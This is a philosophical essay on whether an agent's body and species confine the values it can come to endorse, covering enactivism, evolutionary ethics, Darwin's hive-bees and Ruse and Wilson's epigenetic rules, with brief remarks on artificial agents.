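# Whether an agent's body and species limit the values it can hold

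## What the claim says and what would count against it

Embodied cognition is a family of theories in philosophy and cognitive science which hold that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the environment as well as on the brain. Some writers extend the idea to values. They argue that an animal that tires, starves and dies has the values it does because of its needs, and that a being with different needs would value different things. A stronger claim, called the confinement claim here, is that the members of a species cannot reason their way to values outside the range that their body and surroundings allow. If it is true, moral argument can change human values only within that range, and an artificial agent, whose body is nothing like a human one, might hold values that no human could share.

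### The basic terms

Embodiment means having a particular body, with its needs, senses and abilities, in a particular environment. This alone is a very weak condition. In *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, a Santa Fe Institute workshop report, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) point out that every intelligent system is physical and so has a body in a minimal sense. For them the deeper question is whether the body plays a substantive role in intelligence. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) use a stricter definition in *Glamour muscles*. They reserve the word for a body whose function, design and integrity are under constant negotiation, which includes a bacterium's. Having a body and moving it through space is not enough, so a delivery robot hardly qualifies.

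A value is a standing preference or standard that an agent uses to rank options and is prepared to endorse. Because valuing requires this endorsement, an agent can like something without valuing it. For example, a woman with diabetes may enjoy sweet food as much as she ever did, but no longer rank it highly when she decides what to eat, and she would turn down a pill that restored her old priorities. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the difference between having a desire and identifying with it famous in a 1971 essay, which *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) cites as the classic source.

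Other definitions count different things as values. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala finds the ordinary notion of a preference inadequate and treats human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which is roughly its estimate of how much reward to expect. Under a definition like this, the woman's pull toward cake might well count as one of her values. The choice of definition matters because hardly anyone doubts that bodies shape what creatures find pleasant, but people disagree about whether bodies limit what creatures can come to endorse.

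Reflection is examining one's own values and revising them in light of argument, evidence or other values. The woman reflected when she weighed dessert against her eyesight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism, in its minimal sense, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. This view is compatible with confinement, since "cruelty is wrong" might report a fact about what human beings need. The relevant view here is a stronger realism, found in some accounts, which adds that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* brings out, whether an act is wrong usually depends on somebody's mind, for instance on the intention behind it or the pain that follows. The stronger realism should therefore require only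 that moral truths be independent of the attitudes of whoever is judging.

Strong realism alone does not refute the confinement claim, because some moral truths could hold for everyone and still be impossible for some species to grasp, just as there may be theorems that no human will ever understand. But a realist who also thinks that people discover moral truths, and who counts the abolition of slavery as moral progress, has to explain how that discovery was possible. Either reflection let people grasp a truth outside their frame, or the truth about slavery was within their frame from the start.

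### What embodied cognition offers the argument

Researchers in embodied cognition react against the view that the mind is a computer, with the brain turning sensory signals into symbols and transforming them by rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* sorts their work under three themes. "Replacement" is the proposal to replace symbols and rules with other tools in the science of mind. "Constitution" is the thesis that the body, and perhaps some of the world, is literally part of the cognitive system. "Conceptualization" is the thesis that an organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire, so that creatures with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. This is the thesis in the programme closest to the claim that an agent's body limits its values.

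The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave an early and influential argument for conceptualization. They argue that people learn unfamiliar concepts through metaphor. A child, for example, grasps what an election is by thinking of it as a race. But people must learn some basic concepts in another way, or they would have nothing to build metaphors from. Lakoff and Johnson trace these basic concepts to the experience of moving a human body. *Up*, for instance, is basic for creatures that stand erect. Since abstract concepts grow out of the basic ones, they conclude that the body shapes them all, and that a spherical being would be unable to form some concepts that humans have, though the encyclopedia notes that there are no spherical beings to test.

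Experiments supply better support. The psychologists Tucker and Ellis asked people to press a button to show whether a pictured object, such as a pan, was the right way up. People responded faster with the right hand when the handle pointed right, although the handle's direction was irrelevant to the task. In brain imaging work described in *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher 2026), hearing "kick", "pick" and "lick" coincided with activity in the areas for the foot, the hand and the mouth. Many researchers infer that bodily information is part of what these concepts mean. The psychologists Mahon and Caramazza suggest instead that understanding a word may trigger activity that spreads to motor areas without affecting the word's meaning. It is also unclear what sensory or motor content a concept like *justice* could have, and the encyclopedia describes that debate as far from settled.

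The bodily evidence is weakest for the concepts that matter most to ethics, which is a problem for anyone who wants to get from concepts to values. The inference also has a gap. An agent plausibly cannot endorse what it cannot conceive, so a limit on its concepts would also limit its values. But people understand many things they do not value, as a happily married man understands the monk's ideal of celibacy. Most of what would keep his values in place, if anything does, has to come from something other than his concepts. On the wider programme, *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes a position that both camps could accept: convergent evidence supports the bodily roots of human concepts, but the claim that no disembodied system could be generally intelligent goes beyond the evidence.

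### The argument in four steps

Different authors supply different parts of the case for confinement. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. **Origin.** An agent's values derive from its body and its environment.
2. **Sharing.** The members of a species have enough of both in common to share one value frame, that is, one range of values that they could come to hold.
3. **Confinement.** Reflection works only with values that the agent already holds, so it cannot lead outside the frame.
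4. **Universality.** All this is true of every agent, artificial ones included.

"Value frame" is just a label for this range. Communication researchers use the phrase differently. *Mediale Value-Frames* (Scheufele and Engelmann, 2018) uses it to mean the political and social values against which people set public figures, situations and problems.

The claim about origin has the most defenders. In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, a self-published essay, Bruiger (2018) holds that organisms have their values because natural selection eliminated creatures with different ones. Bruiger extends this to ethics, arguing that beauty, truth and justice are also products of the human organism, even when people present them as universal ideals. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, applies the idea to artificial minds, arguing that their bodily form would shape their preferences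 and help to constitute their "moral universe". The usual mechanism is self-maintenance, the work a living thing must do to keep existing. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) likewise describes things as mattering to an agent because of the conditions under which it persists, not because someone imposed a value from outside.

*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) states Sharing directly when it says that each species has its own typical set of foundational values. But the sets it describes look rather alike. Survival and reproduction come first for nearly every species, social species add society, and species with a culture that the young must learn add education. An intelligent, social species on another planet that teaches its young would have much the same list as ours. If foundational values are this general, agents share frames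 across species as well as within them, and the confinement claim is much weaker.

A footnote in Bruiger's *The Value Alignment Problem* (2021) suggests the idea behind Confinement. Bruiger asks what anyone could appeal to as a basis for changing a goal that really is final. Any consideration that moved the agent would have to be something it already cared about. Preston's *Animality and Morality* (2002) uses studies of the embodied mind to present human reason as an animal activity. If that is right, one might expect reflection to share the body's limits. But that expectation still needs an argument, because arithmetic is also something animals do, and it reaches conclusions about infinite sets.

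Bruiger also defends Universality in the 2021 essay, arguing that a true agent is a system that produces and maintains itself, and that its one final goal is its own existence. Organisms are the only true agents we know, but the same would be true of a real artificial agent. On this view, a machine that doesn't maintain itself has no goals of its own, only those of its programmers.

### When the claim is trivial

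The confinement claim can easily turn into a truism. Let R(b, e) be the set of values that an agent with body b in environment e could come to endorse. Then no such agent ever endorses a value outside R(b, e), because any value it does endorse is one it could come to endorse.

The proof makes no use of any fact about bodies. It works equally well for an agent that could come to endorse anything whatever, whose R would simply be the set of all possible values. To have content, the claim must say something about the size and shape of R:

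- R(b, e) is narrow: it leaves out a large part of the values that some possible agent could hold.
- R(b, e) is much the same across a species: if two agents belong to one species, then R(b₁, e₁) ≈ R(b₂, e₂).
- R(b, e) is different between species: if they belong to different species, the two sets differ substantially.

The claim requires R, the set of values an agent can hold, to be narrow, shared within a species, and different between species. If R were narrow but identical for every agent, values would be limited, but not by species. If R varied from person to person, each of us might be limited to our own set of values, but not to a human one. If R differed between species but was enormous for each, a human and a Martian would disagree only about a few exotic cases.

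The argument depends partly on what e includes. If the environment includes every book a person has read and every argument she has heard, Origin is almost obvious, but Sharing is hard to defend, because a Carthusian monk and a commodities trader live in very different environments. Sharing is much more plausible if e covers only physical and ecological surroundings, but Origin then becomes a bold claim, because it has to explain the monk's and the trader's values without mentioning what either of them learned from other people. The argument needs a single reading of e that makes both steps plausible, and it is easy to switch between the two readings without noticing.

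The other choice concerns b. Newen and Gallagher describe a belt with thirty small motors, in which only the motor pointing north vibrates. After wearing it for seven weeks, eight of nine participants reported a new spatial sense. If the belt gave them a new body, human bodies are more varied and easier to alter than the phrase "the human frame" suggests. If it did not, the same body can support senses its owner never had before, and R(b, e) may be larger than the values of people without belts suggest.

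One person's frame is distinct from the human range, which is everything that human beings have valued or could come to value through experience, argument and culture. In the notation, the human range is the union of R(b, e) over all human bodies and environments. If Sharing is true, each person's frame covers nearly all of that range. Otherwise, the range may be far wider than any one person's frame.

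### What would break each step

A value that somebody endorses must lie inside R, but a value that nobody endorses may lie inside it too, since perhaps nobody has yet had the right experience or met the right argument. Observation can therefore show that a frame is wide, but it can't directly show that a frame is narrow. To make the claim testable, a defender has to use facts about the body to predict some values that the species will not come to hold. A defender who waits for each new value to appear, and then says it was in the frame all along, is only restating the truism.

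The origin claim would fail if values turned out to vary independently of body and physical surroundings. The obvious rival explanation is culture. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mainly social constructions, and if that is right, bodies may supply little more than raw material. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter bodily states and clinical cases in which people lose bodily functions. The workshop report by Millhouse and colleagues includes a case from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, in which drugs that block the junctions between nerve and muscle leave patients paralysed but fully conscious, with their thinking largely intact. One participant added that people with locked-in syndrome have written whole books by blinking. These cases suggest that a mind can keep working without much use of a body, but the patients had all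 had years of ordinary bodily life, so the cases do not show that a mind could develop its values without a body.

That distinction between developing and keeping matters for the whole argument. In the debates over embodied cognition, a feature is a *cause* of a mental process if it helps to bring the process about, and *constitutes* it if the process could not exist without it. Newen and Gallagher illustrate the difference with a car's fuel and its motor. A causal reading of Origin is enough to explain where human values came from, but another agent might still arrive at the same values in another way, such as by learning from human beings. To rule this out, a defender needs the constitutive reading, for which there is much less evidence.

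Variation within a species as great as the variation between species would count against Sharing. Cross-cultural surveys and the historical record are the natural places to look for it. A change in values over time can count against Sharing even if everyone alive at a given moment agrees. Congdon, in *Changing Our Nature*, takes up the old view that morality rests on what creatures like us need to survive and flourish, and asks whether that view requires a human nature that doesn't change through history. If our nature does change, then what "creatures like us" refers to changes with it.

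The woman with diabetes is not a counterexample to Confinement. She stopped ranking cake highly because she wants to keep her sight, which is a bodily concern. Her body also changed, so b changed with it. A healthy brother who changed his diet after reading about her illness would be a cleaner case, but he also wants to keep his sight. A counterexample would need a person whose body and surroundings stay much the same, and who is persuaded by argument to endorse something that her earlier frame excluded. Philosophical argument can help settle whether such a change is possible, and moral history can help settle whether it has ever happened.

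The step has a weakness even without a counterexample. If reflection works only with values an agent already holds, it could still produce values very different from those. A few axioms can generate theorems that nobody would have guessed from looking at them, and a few starting values, combined with new facts and a demand for consistency, might likewise lead to unexpected values. So the premise about how reflection works could be true and R could still be vast. Defenders need to show that the values reachable from human starting points are few.

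Universality would fail if an artificial agent without bodily needs had standing values that it endorsed and used to rank options, and that its designers had not simply written in. A direct rival to universality is the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The relevant evidence comes from simulated agents, whose bodily needs an experimenter can add or remove, and from language models, which are AI systems trained mainly on human text and have bodies only in the sense that they run on physical computers. But Bruiger's definition counts only self-maintaining systems as agents. Under that definition, a machine with stable values and no concern for its own existence is a tool, so no experiment could produce a counterexample. Universality is worth testing only under a weaker definition of "agent", such as a system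 that pursues goals across changing circumstances, whatever keeps it running.

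## How living bodies are said to give rise to values

The case for Origin, the step that derives an agent's values from its body and environment, draws on about ninety years of work in biology and cognitive science. Researchers in this tradition broadly agree that things matter to an organism because it has needs, but they disagree about how needs give rise to values. Some have added so much to the basic account that it is no longer clear whether the body limits an agent's values at all.

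### The tick's world

Jakob von Uexküll (1934), in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, used the word *Umwelt* for the world of one kind of animal, made up of what it can perceive and do. His best-known example is the tick. A female tick is blind and deaf. After mating, she climbs to the tip of a twig, guided by her light-sensitive skin, and waits. She lets go when she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless patch, burrows in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and climbs back up. She cannot taste what she drinks, and in experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any fluid of the right temperature. After this one meal she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

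The mammal's colour, its voice and the flavour of its blood do not exist for the tick. In a later translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake, because it responds only to what has biological significance for it.

The tick example supports the confinement claim less than it may seem to. Uexküll pictured each creature in a meadow inside a soap bubble that holds its own world, and he invited readers to step into the other bubbles. Biologists can work out by experiment what matters to a tick, so humans, at least, can learn about worlds they do not live in. Biologists do not come to crave butyric acid themselves, but that might be because human bodies rule the craving out, or just because nobody has any reason to want it.

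Uexküll, who rejected Darwinian biology, also leaves open why anything should matter to the tick. Later writers have offered two kinds of answer, one based on how organisms are organised and the other on natural selection.

### From self-production to good and bad

Enactivism is a school of cognitive science that grew out of *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Enactivists hold that cognition is part of what an organism does to keep itself going, and that values arise from the same activity. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (2007), Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher write that Weber and Varela, drawing on Kant and the philosopher Hans Jonas, were the first to derive purposes from self-production, in 2002.

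The derivation begins with the fact that a living thing produces itself. In 1972 Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana introduced the term *autopoiesis*, Greek for self-production, to describe a network of processes that keeps regenerating itself and maintains a boundary with its surroundings. In a cell, metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars and depends on people to repair its building.

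A cell's self-production can fail because the cell is far from equilibrium with its surroundings and needs a continual supply of energy. If the supply stops, the cell dies and its matter disperses. Enactivists call this condition *precariousness*. Jonas described the organism's situation as "needful freedom" because an organism constantly replaces its material, so it doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter but always needs more.

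Because the cell can die, events that would otherwise be neutral help or harm it. Sugar in a pond, for example, is neither good nor bad until something in the pond lives on it. Andringa, Van Den Bosch and Wijermans (2015), in *Cognition from life*, describe this as the point at which norms arise, since metabolism sets a standard for what is good or bad for the organism's survival.

On the account so far, whether the cell survives is a matter of luck. Beaulieu and Kriegman observe that whirlpools and soufflés also fall apart, but being prone to decay does not make them intelligent, because they do nothing to prevent it. Di Paolo therefore added another condition, *adaptivity*. When an adaptive system nears the limit of what it can survive, it distinguishes changes that bring it closer to that limit from changes that take it further away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second. A bacterium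 that senses a falling concentration of food changes direction until the concentration rises. It treats the fall as bad in the sense that it acts to reverse it. Enactivists call this activity *sense-making*. *Knowing Groundlessness* describes some interactions as good for the organism, others as bad, and the rest as irrelevant to its self-generation.

Most of this is uncontroversial biology. A critic will question the move from "this event would end the process" to "this event is bad for the organism", if "bad" means more than it does when a mechanic says that sand is bad for an engine. Enactivists can answer that an organism's good is its own because it makes and repairs itself, whereas an engine has an owner. Jonas went further, holding that living things are concerned about their own existence and that we know this because we are living things ourselves. Di Paolo and colleagues grant that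 current scientific tools cannot demonstrate this inward side of life, and that no argument will convince a reader who doesn't find the concern in his own case.

Even if the enactivist argument succeeds, it shows only what is good for an organism, whereas a value is something an agent endorses. A smoker may know that cigarettes are bad for him and still prefer a shorter life with them, and a bacterium swimming toward food endorses nothing. The argument therefore provides at most a starting point from which endorsement must somehow develop.

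### Taste as a stand-in for natural selection

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also starts from autopoiesis, but uses natural selection to explain how needs become preferences. Unlike a river that runs dry, a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, because natural selection eliminated the animals that failed to look after themselves.

Selection by death is slow and wasteful, however, and organisms have evolved ways to anticipate it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these mechanisms *vicarious selectors*. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. On Heylighen's account, the first such selector was the cell membrane, which lets food in and keeps toxins out. Later selectors anticipate harm sooner. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and the sight of a thorn bush lets it avoid the pain. In humans,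 learned associations, beliefs, methods of reasoning and social norms serve a similar purpose over longer periods.

The selectors form a hierarchy, but they do not add up to a single score. Several may evaluate the same situation differently, and Heylighen describes conscious reflection as something like a discussion among them. They can also be wrong, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Natural selection removes organisms that make such mistakes systematically, and evolution has added selectors that make up for the crudeness of the older ones.

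This looks much like the view that evolution builds values in, which Di Paolo and colleagues reject. They imagine a creature whose genes assign the value "food is good", and then a mutation that changes this to "poison is good". If values were built in, poison would have positive value for the mutant even while it was killing it, which they find strange. Their other example is a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until he can survive amounts that would kill most people, and he would die without the drug. The drug is now good for him, and they argue that no inherited module could have assigned it that value, because the value depends on what his whole body has become.

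The mutant seems less strange if a value is what an animal prefers, because it would then have a mistaken preference for poison. Heylighen's theory better explains where preferences come from, and the enactivist theory better explains what makes a preference mistaken. An account of human values needs parts of both, because people do discover that things they prize are bad for them. The patient is a bigger problem for the confinement claim, because his body's needs changed during treatment while his species stayed the same.

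A creature can satisfy a selector without getting the benefit that made the selector useful. People drink diet cola, and couples who use contraception still value sex. So even if every human value began as a proxy for survival and reproduction, those values need not promote either one now, which also makes it harder to infer limits on values from selectors.

### Feeling as a report on the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gives feeling the central role. *Homeostasis* is the regulation that keeps a body's temperature, blood sugar and other quantities within survivable limits, and Damasio holds that feelings are the mind's experience of how that regulation is going. Thirst is unpleasant because the body is short of water, and drinking is pleasant because the shortage is ending. Other researchers have turned the idea into a formula for reward in simulated agents. Damasio extends it to culture,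 arguing that people developed medicine, moral codes and systems of justice partly because suffering felt bad and they looked for remedies.

This helps connect what is good for an organism with what it cares about, because a creature that feels thirst has a motive to drink as well as a need for water. But the body can supply a feeling without determining what the feeling is about. An auditor may feel sick when she finds a forged invoice. Her stomach reacts as it would to bad fish, but the cause is a document, and only someone who had learned what invoices are could react to it that way.

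In a related theory, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa holds that emotions direct attention to the few facts that matter, since nobody can check every fact for relevance before acting. Seager develops this into a theory of value in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*. On this theory, the value we seem to perceive in things is a projection of our emotions, but it depends on *affordances*, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer a creature.

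A defender of Origin could build on Seager's theory, since bodies do much to determine affordances. A twig offers a perch to a sparrow but not to a cow. But a ballot box offers a vote only to people who live under a system of elections. If human values depend on affordances like this one, the environment in which they originate must include culture, and a defender who accepts this can no longer assume that all humans share one environment.

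### Moral words from bodily experience

Lakoff and Johnson, who trace basic concepts to bodily movement, extend their theory to ethics. They argue that people understand morality through metaphors based on experiences of well-being, such as being healthy, strong or clean, or having enough of what they need.

In the metaphor of *moral accounting*, well-being is a kind of wealth. If you help me, I owe you a favour. If I harm you, I must make it up to you, or a court will make me pay. People reason with the metaphor as well as talk with it, and this leads to a familiar disagreement about revenge. If you hit me and I hit you back, I have settled the account, but I have also harmed you, which puts me in your debt. People who believe in retribution stress that the account is settled, while people who reject it stress the new harm.

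In the *moral purity* metaphor, people think of wrongdoing as dirt. We speak of dirty tricks and clean hands, and penitents ask God to wash away their sins. A bodily source for this is easy to see, since creatures that avoid filth and rotting food fall ill less often. The bodily source of moral accounting is less direct. Debts and ledgers are human inventions, so Lakoff and Johnson have to trace the metaphor to the experience of being better off with enough food and shelter than without.

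Neither metaphor determines what people will value. Abolitionists called slavery a stain on the nation, and defenders of racial segregation talked about purity of blood. A bodily metaphor may explain why both sides spoke of cleanliness, but not why they wanted opposite things. Whether disgust sways moral judgments is a separate, experimental question.

Johnson's own theory of moral imagination is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent's body confines its values. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (2018), a master's thesis that defends the theory, explains that moral concepts have clear central cases and uncertain edges. We learn about love from dating, from being close to someone and then apart, and from physical affection, and no list of rules captures everything we go on to count as love. Metaphor is one of the main ways we extend a concept from its central cases to unfamiliar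 ones, and these extensions gradually change the central cases too. On this view, moral thinking starts from bodily experience, but that starting point doesn't fix its limits.

### The case of the honest cashier

Suppose a cashier notices that a customer has overpaid by twenty pounds. Nobody else has noticed, but she runs after him to return the money because she values honesty. We can ask how well each theory explains that.

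The cashier's metabolism gains nothing from the run. Andringa and colleagues use the biologist Ghysen's Rule of Conservative Changes to try to connect values like hers with the needs of cells. Under this rule, new functions in evolution depend on older ones, so only changes that leave the older ones essentially intact can survive. Andringa and colleagues infer that human moral values still have the structure of what was good or bad for single cells. They also distinguish a "coping" mode, in which an organism deals with pressing needs, from a "co-creation" mode, in which it improves its surroundings so that pressing needs arise less often. Perhaps the cashier is co-creating, since everyone in town is better off if people can trust one another with money.

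But a tactful lie might also be co-creation if it keeps the peace. A theory that fits honesty and dishonesty equally well does not explain why she values honesty. Andringa and colleagues also extend their account from groups of single cells to human beings, across billions of years and a roughly 10¹⁴-fold increase in the number of cells, and they rely mainly on the rule to say that nothing essential has changed. If they are right, values that keep the structure of a bacterium's needs should have much the same structure in every species, which is a problem for the confinement claim.

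Heylighen writes that our sense of fairness is rooted in instincts so old that we cannot fully say where it came from. That may be true, but it's hard to treat as evidence. Heylighen also holds that natural selection promotes selfishness at the most basic level, which makes the cashier's honesty harder to explain. The theory can explain it better through social norms, which it lists among the later selectors. She may be honest because she grew up among people who expected honesty. In that case the norm explains her behaviour, and the bodily selectors contribute only indirectly.

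She would very likely feel guilty if she kept the money, as Damasio could point out, but people usually feel guilty about what they already think is wrong. Moral accounting gives her a reason not to keep it, since she would owe the customer, but a swindler understands debts just as well as she does.

All these explanations work better for hunger and pain than for honesty. To explain the cashier's honesty, each has to add an upbringing among other people, which a bacterium lacks.

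### Norms from habit, play and other people

The enactivists Di Paolo and colleagues define value in terms of processes that sustain themselves, could fail, and give rise to an identity. A situation's value is how much it helps or hinders such a process in continuing. Metabolism is the best-studied example, but the definition doesn't mention it, and other processes may fit.

Habits are an obvious candidate, and *The Enactive Approach to Habits* applies the framework to bad habits and addiction. A smoking habit is both self-sustaining and precarious, because each cigarette makes the next one more likely and the habit fades if the smoker stops for long enough. A lighter and a coffee break are good for the habit, and a long flight is bad for it. They are good or bad by the habit's own standard, which conflicts with the needs of the smoker's lungs.

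Other people bring further norms. *Levels and Norm-Development* distinguishes four levels at which agents make sense of their world: the vital, the sensorimotor, the intercorporeal and the linguistic. Examples of what can go well or badly at each level would be, in order, staying alive, gripping a cup properly, standing at a comfortable distance from someone and keeping a promise. *Enactive and simondonian reflections on mental disorders* adds that an agent has to integrate several norms at once, and that social interaction partly constitutes this process. Two strangers who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side illustrate how this could happen, because their interaction keeps them both moving for a few seconds although neither intends it.

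Di Paolo and colleagues also have a theory of play, which they describe as speculative. A child who talks into a banana is changing what the banana means, and they suggest that people learn to manipulate meanings through play. They connect play with a further level of self, characteristic of human beings, which can give the body aims that do not come from metabolism. "Like an alien presence, I set new aims for my body", they write, and their examples are going on a diet and embracing the pain of a yoga class. The flexibility of the human body makes this possible, but they think it also requires language and social norms.

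It is doubtful how much of this follows from the original argument. *Bringing Forth Within* objects that self-maintenance presupposes an identity to maintain, so it can't explain how new identities arise. The paper also doubts that a term introduced to explain the maintenance of life can simply be applied to ways of life. An enactivist can describe what is good or bad for a monastic order once it exists, but it is much less clear that anyone could predict from metabolism that such orders would arise.

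The confinement claim depends most on what happens when these later norms conflict with metabolism, which Di Paolo and colleagues say is far from settled. A prisoner on hunger strike, for example, refuses food for a political cause and may die. If values she acquired from other people can override her need to eat, her body's needs do not by themselves limit what she can endorse. A defender of the confinement claim could reply that political freedom is also a bodily value at root, since captivity is bad for animals generally. But some hunger strikers are already free and fast for others, so the defender would also have to explain concern for strangers as a bodily value.

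### How far care can extend

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), co-written by the biologist Michael Levin, presents a theory of how such concern could grow. It defines *stress* as the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal state, *care* as concern for relieving stress, and *intelligence* as the capacity to identify and seek that relief. It then compares agents by their *cognitive light cones*, the extent in space and time of the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium can try to manage the local concentration of sugar. A dog has a wider range, but it probably cannot care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. Humans can care about events after their own deaths.

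The main biological example in this account is the way cells join into tissues. Channels called gap junctions pass signals directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of its neighbour. When an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell and the calcium spreads, nothing about it indicates which cell was hurt, so all the connected cells respond as though the injury were their own. On this view, the cells are as selfish as before, but the self they serve is larger and can have goals that no single cell could represent, such as the right number of fingers. The process can reverse in cancer, where cells that lose these connections return to the goals of single-celled life and treat the rest of the body as their environment.

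People have no gap junctions between them, so even close friends can tell which of them has a broken leg. The paper suggests that concern can still expand if sensors that normally monitor an agent's own state begin to take in information about others. That can't be the whole explanation, because a torturer is also well informed about other people's stress. The agent must also want to relieve that stress, and here the paper draws on Buddhist thought. A *bodhisattva* is someone who takes responsibility for the flourishing of all sentient beings, having understood that there is no enduring self whose interests deserve special attention. The paper treats the bodhisattva's vow as a commitment to enlarge one's own goals.

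The dog's limits look like the kind of value frame that the confinement claim describes. But according to the proposal, the expansion of care comes under rational control in advanced agents, so reflection could move the boundary. The vow is a design principle for intelligence, however, and not evidence that anyone has managed to care equally about every sentient being. The light cone also measures how far an agent's goals reach, which reveals little about what those goals are. Two people could be equally concerned about the next thousand years while one hoped to spread a religion and the other to abolish it.

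A defender of confinement could concede that care has no fixed outer boundary but insist that it always aims to relieve stress. Whether this limits values depends on what stress means. If it means bodily distress and its analogues, the limit is real, but a mathematician who wants a more elegant proof of a theorem that everyone already accepts seems to want something outside it. The paper's own definition is so much broader that wanting anything at all could count as stress, and then no possible value would be excluded.

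## Evolutionary arguments that each species has its own values

If values begin with bodily needs, we can expect creatures with different needs to have different values. This is the idea behind Sharing, the step according to which members of a species share one value frame and other species have different ones. We know of no other species that argues about ethics, so defenders of this step rely mostly on thought experiments. They imagine that an animal with habits unlike ours can reason and talk, and ask what it would think is right.

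### Darwin's hive-bees

The best-known example is Darwin's argument in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect was about as good as a human being's. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company and feel some sympathy for its companions. These instincts persist, whereas hunger or anger passes once satisfied. An animal with a good memory will therefore feel dissatisfied when it recalls acting on a passing desire instead of a social instinct. Darwin gives the example of a swallow, which sometimes deserts her chicks in late autumn to migrate. She would feel remorse if she could not stop picturing them dying of cold and hunger. Language then lets a community tell its members what it expects of them, and habit makes them readier to comply.

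This explains why an animal might have a conscience, but not what the animal would feel obliged to do. In a beehive, the workers kill the drones, who are their brothers, and the queen kills daughters who could become queens. Darwin wrote that if people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

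According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutality of bees moral in this passage. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected more usefully that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder way of controlling the population. He assumed that reflection could lead bees away from the duties their instincts suggested, which contradicts the confinement claim. Darwin answered that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, so there was little reason to expect mildness from bees. But that answer only describes what people have done, and many societies that once accepted infanticide now treat it as murder, so the human case fits Sidgwick's guess at least as well as Darwin's.

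Darwin's wording also puts human beings in the hive. Read literally, his example changes the conditions of life but not the species, so humans could have had a bee's morality. Darwin then discusses the bee itself, so he probably had both cases in mind, but only the case of the bee supports Sharing.

Darwin's wider theory also gives the species no special role, because neither instinctive nor reasoned sympathy stops at the species boundary. He held that social instincts cover only an animal's own community, never the whole species, which is why tribes that condemned murder among themselves could honour the murder of outsiders. In his account, as tribes merged into nations, reason helped people see that they ought to extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only "an artificial barrier" kept it from reaching people everywhere, and eventually some people extended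 it to animals.

### Moral codes foreign to ours

A century later, the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson gave the idea a genetic mechanism. *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (Ruse and Wilson, 1986) argues that human thinking follows *epigenetic rules*, inherited biases in development that make people more likely to learn or prefer some things than others. People easily acquire phobias of snakes and heights, for example, but very rarely of electric sockets. In an experiment with the Dani people of New Guinea, whose language had few words for colours, volunteers learned new colour terms about twice as quickly when the terms matched the four main hues (blue, green, yellow and red) as when the terms fell between those hues.

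Ruse and Wilson's moral example is sibling incest. Children who live closely together before about age six seldom form strong sexual bonds with each other later, even if they are unrelated. Researchers found this pattern among children raised together in Israeli kibbutzim. Ruse and Wilson infer that natural selection produced this inhibition because inbreeding harms offspring, and that incest taboos reinforce it.

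They then argue that intelligent species with different genetic histories would probably have different moral premises, because moral premises arise from epigenetic rules, which are products of a species' genetic history. They write that it is easy to conceive of an intelligent species that considers cannibalism, parricide and the love of darkness and decay highly moral. In their view, we might agree with it if we had not descended from savanna apes. They conclude that no moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species, and that one species' moral code cannot be translated into another's.

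Ruse and Wilson have much better evidence for the biases than for this conclusion. The inhibition about incest responds to a shared childhood, not kinship, so it doesn't stop a brother and sister who grew up apart. Most people would still disapprove if such a couple married knowingly, and that judgement depends on knowledge of kinship that the inhibition cannot supply. So even in Ruse and Wilson's best example, the norm that people endorse covers different cases from the bias behind it.

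Ruse and Wilson say that the rules do not blindly force people into particular behaviour, and that no known genetic make-up rules out reflection. They also propose a "comparative ethics", which would study the moral systems that other intelligent species might evolve and place ours among them. Anyone who could do this would understand those species' codes in some detail, as a biologist understands what matters to a tick. The claim that codes cannot be translated must therefore be weaker than the claim that humans could not understand them, and it leaves open whether a human could come to endorse one.

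The historian of science Robert Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees with Darwin that human morality comes from an evolved capacity, but holds that we cannot coherently conceive of an alien morality fundamentally different from our own. The bee example shows why this view is appealing. A sister who kills her brother for the good of the colony does something horrible, but for a reason that people recognise. If aliens killed at random and felt no obligation about it either way, we would probably call them dangerous rather than say they had a strange morality. Perhaps a code counts as moral only if it involves something like concern for a common good. Alien moralities would then have to resemble ours, but partly by definition. Aliens could still have standing values of other kinds, which the confinement claim also covers.

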